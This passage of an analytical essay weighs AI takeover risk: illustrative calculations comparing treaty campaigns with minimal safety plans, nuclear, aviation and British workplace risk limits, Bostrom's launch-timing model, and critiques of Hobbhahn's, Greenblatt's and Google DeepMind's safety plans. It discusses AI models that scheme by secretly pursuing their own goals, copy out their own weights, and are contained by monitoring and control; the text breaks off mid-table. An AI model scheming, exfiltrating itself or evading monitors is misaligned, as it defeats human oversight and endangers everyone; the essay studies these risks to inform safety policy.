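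The estimates also cover different events. Greenblatt's 7 percent and Kokotajlo's 15 percent both apply to a Plan A, but Greenblatt was estimating only the risk of takeover. If Kokotajlo's total catastrophe also covers dictatorship or a devastating war, the two could agree about the risk of takeover.

The estimates are also hard to compare because the circumstances that lead to a plan's adoption can themselves affect the risk. If the American and Chinese governments ever adopt Plan A, it will probably be because their leaders have become frightened of AI, and frightened leaders would be more careful in many other ways. This explains some of the gap between 15 percent and more than 50 percent. Similarly, a company that follows Shlegeris's plan is probably careful, and would be somewhat safer than average even without the plan. Subtracting one conditional estimate from another will therefore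 usually make the plan look more effective than it is.

All these numbers are judgments. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. An estimate of 15 percent reflects how strongly one well-informed person expects an outcome, and another can arrive at 60 percent from the same evidence. Carlsmith's own figure at least doubled in about a year. Splitting the question into steps, as he did, makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but each step is still a judgment.

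### Treaty or safer race

Rough numbers can still help to show what a disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of Plan A, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it happens, and a 90 percent chance of racing, with a risk of 50 percent. The total risk is then

0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 50% = 1.5% + 45% = 46.5%.

The numbers are only illustrative. They exclude Plans B, C and S, and they are based on the assumption that Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" and "loss of control" are the same thing. Fifty percent is also the lowest possible reading of "more likely than not".

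If a campaign for a treaty raised the chance of Plan A from 10 to 20 percent, the total risk would fall to 43 percent. If work on minimal plans instead cut the risk under racing from 50 to 45 percent, the total would fall to 42 percent. Cutting the risk under racing by a tenth lowers the total slightly more than doubling the chance of a treaty does, because it helps in the 90 percent of cases in which there is no treaty.

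The result depends heavily on how dangerous racing is to begin with:

| Risk under racing | Total risk at the start | After raising the chance of Plan A to 20% | After cutting the racing risk by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 27% | 24% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 43% | 42% |
| 60% | 55.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 67% | 69% |

Someone who thinks racing carries a 30 percent risk of disaster should much prefer work on minimal plans to campaigning for a treaty. At 60 percent the two are equally good, and above that campaigning is better, because preventing a race does more good when the race is more likely to end in disaster. This may explain part of the dispute, since halt advocates tend to think racing is extremely dangerous and could therefore favor campaigning even if they agreed with defenders of minimal plans about everything else.

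The comparison also depends on the starting chance of a treaty. If Plan A already had a 50 percent chance, and the risk from racing were back at 50 percent, raising Plan A's chance by another ten points would lower the total risk by 3.5 points, while making the race safer would lower it by only 2.5. Nobody knows whether the two improvements in the example would take similar effort. If, at the example's original treaty odds, the effort that raises Plan A's chance by ten points would cut the racing risk by only three, the treaty campaign would result in the lower total risk, at 43 percent against 43.8.

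People don't have to choose between the two efforts. If both succeeded in the original example, the total risk would be 39 percent, which is nearly as low as adding their separate gains would suggest but still terrible. The inputs are also very uncertain. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A between 5 and 20 percent, and going from the low end to the high end lowers the total risk from 48.25 percent to 43, a bigger change than either effort achieves alone.

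A further complication is that halt advocates think minimal plans make a slowdown less likely. Kokotajlo criticized a similar argument in the interview, when he raised the possible objection that tools for limiting surveillance might embolden governments to collect more data. He said that worrying about emboldening people by partly solving a problem is "not in general a very good argument". He was not talking about safety plans, but the halt advocates' reasoning has the same form and can be quantified.

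Suppose a minimal plan cuts the racing risk from 50 to 45 percent but reassures so many people that the chance of Plan A falls from 10 to 5 percent. The total risk drops from 46.5 to 43.5 percent, so the plan is still worth publishing. It would be worth publishing even if it eliminated the chance of Plan A, because the treaty was already unlikely and the total risk would still fall to 45 percent.

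Other assumptions reverse this. If the plan lowers the racing risk by only one percentage point and halves the chance of Plan A, the total rises to 47.3 percent. If racing carries an 80 percent risk, a plan that cuts it to 75 percent but eliminates any chance of a treaty raises the total from 73.5 to 75 percent. So a halt advocate who thinks that racing is very likely to end in catastrophe, or that minimal plans barely help, can consistently believe that publishing them does harm. But they must also believe that the plans reduce support for a treaty, and there is still very little evidence of that.

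## Nuclear, aviation and workplace risk limits set against takeover estimates

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and workplaces have long had to decide how much risk is too much, and some have set numerical limits. Nobody chose these limits with AI in mind, so they offer an outside check on the absolute claim that the risk left under a plan is acceptable. But comparing them directly with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe would be misleading, because they count different events, cover different lengths of time and protect different people.

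### What the regulators' numbers measure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for power plants in 1986, after the commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident recommended changes. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), an NRC staff paper, restates them. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 in 2,000 people a year, the goal would be a risk of no more than 1 in 2 million a year. The same fraction applies to cancer deaths in the surrounding population.

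The NRC also has a more practical target of no more than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this target would average one such accident a century. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone outside the plant, so the target is not a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death.

The staff describe these goals as something to strive for, not as limits, and the NRC does not use them to license individual plants. When an advisory committee suggested adding an upper limit, above which the NRC would act immediately, the staff recommended no change. The NRC has avoided committing to a single number, even in a heavily quantified industry. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis of the NRC's new licensing rule for reactors, criticizes the rule for still not clearly defining "safe enough".

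The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure in an airliner's systems catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Every such failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen to any airplane of that type during the type's whole service life. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) translates this into an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The FAA treats the number as a guideline and generally wants more than a calculation. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

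The allowance of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of failure, so it is much smaller than the risk of flying. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to get below one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that total. Accidents with causes other than aircraft systems add to the total risk.

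Figures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, are easier to use here because they refer to one person's chance of dying in a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. For the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups and seldom asks for further precautions. Between the upper limit and one in a million, a company may go ahead only if it makes the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

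Workers are allowed to face ten times as much risk as the public, perhaps partly because they have agreed to do the job and are paid for it. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do far better, so an activity that only just meets the upper limit would be unusually dangerous by British standards. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died on the job, as did about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades.

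### Fifteen percent as a yearly risk

Kokotajlo's estimate of about 15 percent for Plan A doesn't come with a yearly rate. To get one, suppose that the danger lasts ten years and is equally great in each of them. If *p* is the yearly risk, the chance of getting through all ten years is

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.85, so *p* = 1 − 0.85^(1/10) ≈ 0.016.

That is about 1.6 percent a year, or 1 in 62. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this is also each person's yearly risk of dying in it. That risk compares with the other limits as follows.

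| Benchmark | Level | How many times higher the takeover risk is |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 16 |
| HSE limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 160 |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year | 16,000 |
| Aviation objective for all aircraft systems | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 19 |
| FAA guideline for one catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1,900 |

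The aviation rows use the takeover risk per hour, which is about 1.9 in a million if the risk is constant over the decade. Dividing the 15 percent risk per decade by the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour would give a ratio of 150 million, almost all of it due to the different time periods.

HSE puts the ordinary risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100 a year. On these assumptions, an average person would be more likely to die in an AI catastrophe during the decade than from all other causes combined.

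The risk would probably be concentrated around a few decisions, such as whether to give a new system much more power, rather than spread evenly over the years. If the whole 15 percent fell in one year, that year's risk would be 1,500 times the public limit. Spread evenly over 50 years, the annual risk would be about 32 times the limit, and it would take roughly 1,600 years to bring it below the limit. The exact multiple therefore means little, but a 15 percent risk exceeds the limit on any plausible schedule.

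A yearly limit is also designed for activities that continue indefinitely, such as running a chemical plant, whereas the transition to superintelligence might happen only once, so it may be fairer to compare lifetime totals. A person exposed to a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year for 80 years has about a 0.8 percent chance of dying from that hazard. A 15 percent risk is about 19 times as high, which is still a large gap, though far smaller than the factor of 160.

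The multiples also depend on how many people the catastrophe would kill. HSE's limits apply to the risk of death, but Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" may include a dictatorship that most people survive. If the average catastrophe killed half of humanity, all the multiples would be half as large.

The choice of forecaster can matter even more. Globaia's *How It Could Go* similarly converts forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The AI experts in the tournament gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year over 75 years, or four times HSE's limit for the public. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within the public limit but still around 50 times the broadly acceptable level. These are forecasts of extinction in general, and the people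 who write minimal plans are usually far more worried. But someone who shares the superforecasters' view could think that AI development is within the range regulators tolerate, provided developers take every reasonable precaution.

### A loss that strikes everyone at once

Two hazards could each give every person on Earth a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year but differ in how the deaths are distributed. If the first kills people independently, about 800,000 die and everyone else survives. If the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise harms nobody, the expected number of deaths is the same, but only this hazard could leave no survivors to mourn the dead, rebuild, or have children.

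A failed handover to superintelligence might also leave nobody to learn from the accident and no chance of a second attempt. By contrast, the NRC wrote its safety goals after Three Mile Island, and the aviation figure came from accident records. Regulators in both industries could tolerate some failures partly because they learned from each one how to prevent the next.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The yearly takeover risk of 1.6 percent is 80 times that limit, and the death toll could be 160 million times larger.

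HSE's criterion can't sensibly be extended to an accident that could kill 8 billion people. One simple extension would lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, so such an accident would have to happen less than once in 800 billion years, far longer than the age of the universe. HSE based the criterion on one cluster of industrial plants, at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not be suitable even for a burst dam.

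Regulators disagree much more about large accidents than about individual risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many use the same individual limit of one in a million a year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators therefore have no agreed rule that could be extended to an accident that kills everyone, although all of these regulators become stricter as the possible death toll rises.

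### Thresholds proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked early on how such limits could work for the most advanced AI models. They distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be, such as a maximum yearly chance that a model helps terrorists obtain a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do before its developer needs more safeguards, such as a test score for giving useful instructions on making such a weapon.

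A risk threshold concerns what people care about, but nobody can estimate AI risk reliably, whereas developers can at least test what their models can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, and then rely mainly on the capability tests. They don't propose a number, and they think regulators would be the most legitimate people to set one, after a public discussion of what society will accept.

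Fixing the limit beforehand prevents a company from looking at its risk estimate and then deciding that this level is acceptable. But it can tempt the company to adjust the estimate instead. If the limit were 1 percent, a company that believed its risk was 2 percent could find reasons to write 0.9 percent. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or giving each step in a chain of events to a different assessor, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final figure.

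Governments have mostly not specified an acceptable probability of AI takeover. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but they could define these by capabilities instead of probabilities. The European Union's AI Act requires precautions for the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but developers can't determine from this whether a 1 percent chance of takeover is too high.

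Among the people in this dispute, Shlegeris comes closest to naming a figure. He suggests that coordination should bring the overall risk down to about 1 percent, a target that makes his own plan look unacceptable. Even that target is lax by the standards of British industry. Spread over ten years, it is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which equals HSE's limit for workers and is ten times its limit for the public. Meeting the public limit would require a total risk of about 0.1 percent over the decade.

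If several companies are building superintelligence, they would also have to share the allowance. American regulators of rocket launches faced a smaller version of this problem when they set limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, which were originally 30 in a million each and were later replaced with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If the world's allowance for takeover were 0.1 percent over a decade and five companies shared it equally, each would get 0.02 percent. A company that judged its own risk against the full 0.1 percent could use up the other companies' shares.

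### What regulators can refuse

The comparison with industry leaves out a difference in power. A regulator can usually stop a reactor from being built by refusing to license it, but someone who writes a minimal plan can't stop a developer. Suppose nobody can shut down a reactor, and an engineer tells its operator how to cut the yearly accident risk from 5 percent to 1.6 percent. The advice would be useful, and it wouldn't amount to approving the reactor. Industrial limits therefore count against the absolute claim that the risk under a minimal plan is acceptable, but they can't refute the comparative claim that the plan lowers risk.

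These risk limits also count against governments more than against authors, because a government can refuse a license, at least within its own territory. The case for a halt is partly that governments should treat AI as they already treat reactors.

Industrial regulators do sometimes compare a technology's risks with those of its alternatives. One of the NRC's goals is that nuclear power should be no riskier to society than other viable ways of generating electricity. But the NRC is comparing reactors with alternatives such as coal plants, which society already tolerates. A developer that compares its plan with a reckless race is using an intolerable baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn about this when they discuss whether a company's risk estimate should account for what its competitors will do. If it should, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

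HSE would normally rule out an activity in the unacceptable range whatever its benefits, but it permits exceptions for exceptional reasons and notes that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. A company might argue that racing a dangerous rival is an exceptional reason, but HSE does not let a plant operator decide for itself that its reasons are exceptional.

Benefits differ too. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says in its guide to tolerable risk that people accept some hazards more readily than others, so the limits for nuclear power need not apply unchanged to every industry. Superintelligence might cure most diseases, which would be a larger benefit than cheap electricity. If the benefits are large enough, the right risk limit for AI could be much higher than for a power station.

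### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make extinction risk from AI a serious subject, takes the argument from benefits close to its limit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, a comparison Kokotajlo made. He thinks superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die before long unless medicine improves enormously.

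His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that an average person now has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

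(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same calculation would give a maximum risk of 33 percent. Kokotajlo's 15 percent is below both limits.

The 97 percent figure has little bearing on a halt, because halt advocates in this dispute want to stop only until superintelligence is safe. Bostrom's second model is much more relevant, because it lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting also carries risk, because an average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research improves a person's chances by more than the delay harms them.

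Bostrom derives a formula for the best delay:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Here *p*₀ is the risk if the launch happens now, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results for starting risks of 15 and 50 percent:

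| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in risk from research | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | None | 15% |
| 15% | 20% | 1.9 years | 9.8% |
| 15% | 50% | 2.1 years | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

Each year's reduction is proportional to the remaining risk, so a 20 percent reduction takes the risk from 50 to 40 percent in the first year. Whenever waiting is worthwhile in this model, the risk remaining at launch depends only on how fast research is going, and a higher starting risk makes the wait longer.

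The lower half of the table makes it hard to use Bostrom to defend racing. Someone who thinks racing carries a 50 percent risk should want to wait between four and nine years at these rates of progress, even if they care only about how long people now alive will live. A company following a minimal plan can usually wait only a few months. But the model also allows far more risk than any industrial regulator would. Under it, launching at a 15 percent risk is justified if research is reducing that risk by only a tenth each year.

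In Bostrom's extended model, caring less about the distant future favors a longer delay, at least when life after the launch is no better than life now. Expecting a much better life after the launch favors launching earlier. So does giving extra weight to the worst-off, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and allowing for this favors somewhat more caution.

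In Bostrom's more detailed models, researchers make especially rapid progress once they have the system to study, so the best strategy is often to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to give up part of its lead for this pause, which is essentially Plan C. He is more wary of bans, which might become permanent, push development into secret military projects, or require oppressive enforcement.

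Bostrom also says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. His note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. One commenter thought these caveats were not enough, because the paper's conclusion depends on an unusual set of assumptions while many of its sentences read as unqualified statements of fact. The surgery comparison is a fair example, since Bostrom offers it as the appropriate analogy without repeating that it leaves out future generations.

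### Consent and people not yet born

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but the mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He guesses that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and a seriously ill person might answer differently from a healthy one. But Bostrom doesn't have evidence of people's wishes about AI either. His models show which launch dates would best serve people's interests under certain assumptions, and someone may reasonably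 refuse a gamble that would be good for them on average.

Bostrom acknowledges that these interests conflict. An 85-year-old with heart disease might benefit from a launch next year, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer one. Averaging over everyone hides this conflict, but the child still bears a risk largely for the older person's benefit. HSE sets upper limits on risk partly to prevent such trades. It calls them an equity-based criterion, which gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection, and warns that weighing costs against benefits alone puts no upper bound on risk.

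The other main reply is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In his model, a 15 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 15 percent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. He suggests in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. These outcomes are very different for anyone who cares about later generations, because the 6.8 billion survivors of the second could have descendants.

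Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future people count as much as present ones, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. He has set that perspective aside for later work, and Häggström objects that there may not be time for a sequel if people in power act on the first paper. In Bostrom's defense, governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But a parent who would accept a 15 percent risk in exchange for a longer life might still refuse it for the sake of future grandchildren, whom Bostrom's calculations also leave out.

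## The 2025 short-timeline plan and the argument that some plan beats none

A limit on risk protects people only if somebody can enforce it, and Marius Hobbhahn wrote his January 2025 post for a world where nobody does. He argued that AI models were now so capable that it was irresponsible for companies to continue without a clear plan. His median forecast was that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, and that each company would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. He thought a plan was necessary even if the chance of this was only a little above 10 percent.

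Evidence from the following year partly supported Hobbhahn's plan. *Have we already lost?*, a two-part review from April 2026, concludes that the AI safety community has not passed the point of no return. But it reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete had kept growing exponentially, or faster, and that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Both findings make plans that needed more time less likely to work. The review also finds that ambitious technical safety research had largely not paid off. Hobbhahn had assumed something similar when he planned around modest improvements to existing tools.

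### What the plan asks for

Hobbhahn's political assumptions were equally modest. He assumed that governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory or require outside audits, but would pass no major laws in the United States or Britain and sign no major treaties. In his scenario, the American government and military protect the leading project from spies and hackers, but governments don't slow any developer down.

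Hobbhahn thought catastrophe was the default outcome unless a developer achieved at least two things. One was to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and to keep the model from copying them out itself. Most other precautions lose their value after a theft, because nobody can make the thief use them. Hobbhahn asked for the fourth of five levels on a widely used security scale. A reader replied that this would not stop the most capable states if they made the theft a top priority. Hobbhahn doubted that a company could reach the fifth level in two or three years.

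The other requirement is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. An AI schemes if it secretly works toward its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The developer must have a model that doesn't scheme, catch it when it does, or make sure that its schemes fail. The developer can then use the model to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next model safe. Hobbhahn's plan therefore only covers the period until this research begins, and relies on future research to work out how to align superintelligence.

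Hobbhahn divided the measures into two layers. The first contains what he considered essential. Besides the testing and security found in most minimal plans, the developer tries to keep its models reasoning in language that people can read and that reflects the models' real reasons for acting, so that it can monitor the reasoning too. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the developer mainly relies on control, which means restricting and checking the model on the assumption that it is scheming. It also studies how scheming develops. The second layer contains better training methods, longer-term research, openness about the company's reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first. He compared all this to making sure a car has brakes before considering airbags or seat belts.

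Hobbhahn acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. He was willing to see ordinary uses of AI cost twice as much, and high-stakes uses up to five times as much, to keep the AI's reasoning readable. But he noted that a company unwilling to wait longer than three months might also refuse to pay for this. He also doubted that companies could develop the safety culture he wanted in time.

Hobbhahn also wrote that a better version would state how much risk to expect and how much the developer should be willing to take. This is the most serious gap for the dispute about normalization, because a reader of the plan can't tell whether following it would leave a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance of takeover. Hobbhahn suggested that someone assume a certain budget for safety and estimate how much risk it would remove compared with doing nothing. He thought even rough guesses would be informative.

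### Two replies to Hobbhahn

The reader who pointed out that Hobbhahn's assumption excluded political work also sketched a plan centered on governments. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, and choose people who are good at explaining misalignment to senior policymakers and have them practice. They would also prepare detailed proposals for when governments became worried, and work out what the trailing companies should do if one company got an unbeatable lead. The reader thought it very hard to predict what the American government would do, since it had changed course suddenly before, as when it passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. Hobbhahn liked the idea and suggested that someone write a companion piece on a plan that relies mainly on governance.

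His assumption that nobody is willing to stop racing has since become less secure. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reports on a 2026 statement called *Pacing the frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts more than 1,350 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. Signing a statement is much easier than slowing down, and the tools would take time to build, but someone writing a plan today has less justification for leaving governments out.

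Another reader broadly liked the plan but thought its tone too gloomy. Hobbhahn had written that any plan without the first layer would "very likely yield catastrophically bad results". The reader imagined a developer that kept its AI's reasoning readable and monitored it, but skipped control as a second line of defense. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's words meant that this developer was very likely heading for catastrophe. The reader couldn't see how anyone could believe this without also believing that the full plan would very likely fail. The reader thought readable reasoning and monitoring would very probably be enough to keep that first AI from scheming successfully, but was uncertain about what would happen afterwards.

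Hobbhahn conceded the point. He said a more accurate wording would be that leaving out a measure "clearly exceeds the risk threshold I'm willing to take", and that humanity clearly should not take such a risk either. That threshold was well below a 100 percent chance of catastrophe.

This changed a prediction into a judgment about acceptable risk, but Hobbhahn applied that judgment only to developers who do less than he recommends. He didn't say whether a developer that does everything on his list would get below the same threshold, though his remark that the list was nowhere near sufficient suggests it wouldn't.

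### Why people who reject a plan may want to read it

Hobbhahn's plan, like OpenAI's, relies on AI to help align AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject it too. But Bensinger explains why they wanted OpenAI to publish a plan they disagreed with.

Yudkowsky and Soares reasoned that a company that writes down its plan has to put its crucial assumptions in one place. It can then notice when two of them conflict or when new evidence has undermined one, and change its policies. Companies can also compete to have the most sensible plan. Yudkowsky and Soares were happy for a company to leave out sensitive details or to write a plan that branches depending on what it learns, but they wanted something more concrete than a promise to be especially conscientious once very capable AI arrives.

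Yudkowsky's impression at the time was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plans at all, rather than secret plans that were better or worse than OpenAI's. One reader doubted this and thought it more likely that the companies had done plenty of thinking without agreeing on a strategy or writing it up. Outsiders can't easily tell these situations apart, which is a reason to ask for a written plan.

Hobbhahn wanted companies to publish their plans so that governments, academics and civil society could criticize and improve them. He also argued on moral grounds that a company that says it is building something that will affect nearly everyone should let nearly everyone understand why it might or might not be safe. This argument should also appeal to advocates of a halt, since people who read a company's plan may decide that the company should stop.

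### Whether Google DeepMind has a plan

Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) three months after Hobbhahn's post. The paper proposes two lines of defense against misalignment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work. The developer tries to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals, and also monitors the model and limits its access in case the training fails. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, had read little beyond the extended abstract but was pleased to see an "anytime" plan, which a company could put into effect quickly.

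When a company publishes a plan, critics can count the conditions it depends on, which they can't do if the company has published nothing. One critic, who thought this the best plan from any frontier company, listed eight conditions and argued that the plan would fail if any of them were false. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight were true. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, and the plan's two lines of defense give it some protection against a single failure.

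Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment work, denied in a 2026 exchange that its plan was to have AI systems do the alignment research. He compared using AI for research to hiring staff, and said it would be misleading to describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work. A critic then asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah replied that it didn't make sense to have a plan, as AI safety researchers use the word. His approach was to forecast capabilities and risks, work out how to address them, and repeat. He thought the defenses in the paper might work all the way to superintelligence, but he expected surprises.

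The critic found this alarmingly vague and offered ten-to-one odds that projects like Apollo and the Manhattan Project had high-level roadmaps early on, with plausible ways of tackling the main problems. Shah answered that the paper also contained a roadmap by that standard.

One of the paper's main research directions is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Another participant asked how likely this was to fail, what Google DeepMind would do if it failed, and whether it would then be too late to try for a pause. Shah agreed that the paper was not a plan in the sense of answering such questions. He said that someone who claimed the company had no plan would be misleading people but not misinformed. He pointed out that outside AI safety, people don't expect a plan to include the probability of its own failure. He doubted that the Baruch Plan,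 the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, explained what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked.

The participant checked and found that it didn't. But everyone knew that if the Baruch Plan failed, the nuclear arms race would continue. Outsiders have little idea what Google DeepMind would do if amplified oversight failed, which makes it hard for them to judge whether society should let the company go ahead.

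Much of this exchange is about the meaning of the word "plan", but the request for a fallback is reasonable whatever one calls the document. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, so he has less reason to want a fallback than someone who puts the risk at 50 percent. Shah also complained that hardly anyone outside the company seemed to care whether the paper was consistent or likely to work, and that some dismissed it without reading it. If that is true, publishing a plan does less to expose bad assumptions than Yudkowsky and Soares hoped.

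### "Shut everything down"

Ryan Greenblatt made an earlier argument, about a plan of his own, that is closer to the halt advocates' complaint. In 2023 he wrote a ready-to-go plan for reducing catastrophic risk once AI systems were about as capable as humans, based on what researchers already roughly knew how to do. He released it about a year later, unfinished and by his own account out of date, and he didn't particularly recommend reading it. Near the end, he wrote that carefully implementing such a plan was "probably better than 'shut everything down' for most AI labs".

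One critic was glad that Greenblatt had shared the document but disagreed with this sentence. The critic was also alarmed that the document seemed to shift between arguments that a measure was tractable and arguments that it was meaningfully helpful. For example, a company may find it cheap and easy to have one AI monitor another, but this doesn't show that the monitor would catch an AI that was trying to take over. Readers who confuse the two may think that a long list of feasible measures would greatly reduce risk.

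Greenblatt replied that he had acknowledged at the start of the document that a company's best option might be to delay training and wait for more safety research. He had then assumed that the company was determined to follow the plan but would accept only limited delay. He also thought it useful to have an achievable goal to fight for besides a shutdown.

His answer depended mostly on who would be stopping. If the United States had broad, strong and durable political will to reduce the risk of AI takeover, he thought its government should stop companies from building more powerful AI and put enormous effort into safety research. The will had to last because chips would accumulate during the stop, and developers could make a sudden leap if it ended carelessly. He had some sympathy for people who would oppose even this because they cared only about people alive today, a view that Bostrom later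 modeled in detail. He wouldn't campaign for regulations that slowed AI mainly as a side effect, partly because he thought this lacked integrity.

Advising a single company to shut down is different, because the company may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is more careful than its rivals. Greenblatt thought the United States was very far from having the necessary political will, and that weaker measures were therefore worth pursuing. The critic could accept all this and still be right to object to treating a measure as helpful because it is tractable, since a lack of political will doesn't make a feasible measure any more effective.

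### When a plan lowers the total risk

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a very capable AI. Let *p* be the chance that it proceeds, *r* the risk of AI takeover if it proceeds, and *s* the risk if it stops. The total risk is

*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*s*.

Hobbhahn's assumption that nobody will stop racing amounts to setting *p* at 100 percent. The total risk is then *r*, so any plan that reduces *r* is better than none. The argument is less certain if the developer might stop and having a plan makes stopping less likely.

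To begin with, let *s* be zero, so that stopping removes all the danger. If *p* stays at 90 percent and a plan cuts *r* from 50 to 30 percent, the total risk falls from 45 to 27 percent. But suppose the developer was undecided, with *p* at 50 percent, and the plan reassures it so much that *p* rises to 90 percent. The total risk then goes up:

- without the plan, 0.5 × 50% = 25%;
- with the plan, 0.9 × 30% = 27%.

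The project has become much safer, but it has also become much more likely to happen.

When *s* is zero, a plan does harm only if it increases *p* by a larger factor than it reduces *r*. Reducing *r* from 50 to 30 percent divides it by five-thirds, so this plan can't do harm if *p* was already 60 percent or more, even if the developer then becomes certain to proceed. But if a weaker plan only reduces *r* from 50 to 49 percent, a rise in *p* from 50 to just over 51 percent cancels the benefit. This is why it matters whether Greenblatt's measures were helpful or merely tractable.

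Stopping is rarely completely safe, because rivals may continue. The next table uses the same undecided developer and changes only the risk if the developer stops.

| Risk if the developer stops (*s*) | Total risk without the plan | Total risk with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 27% |
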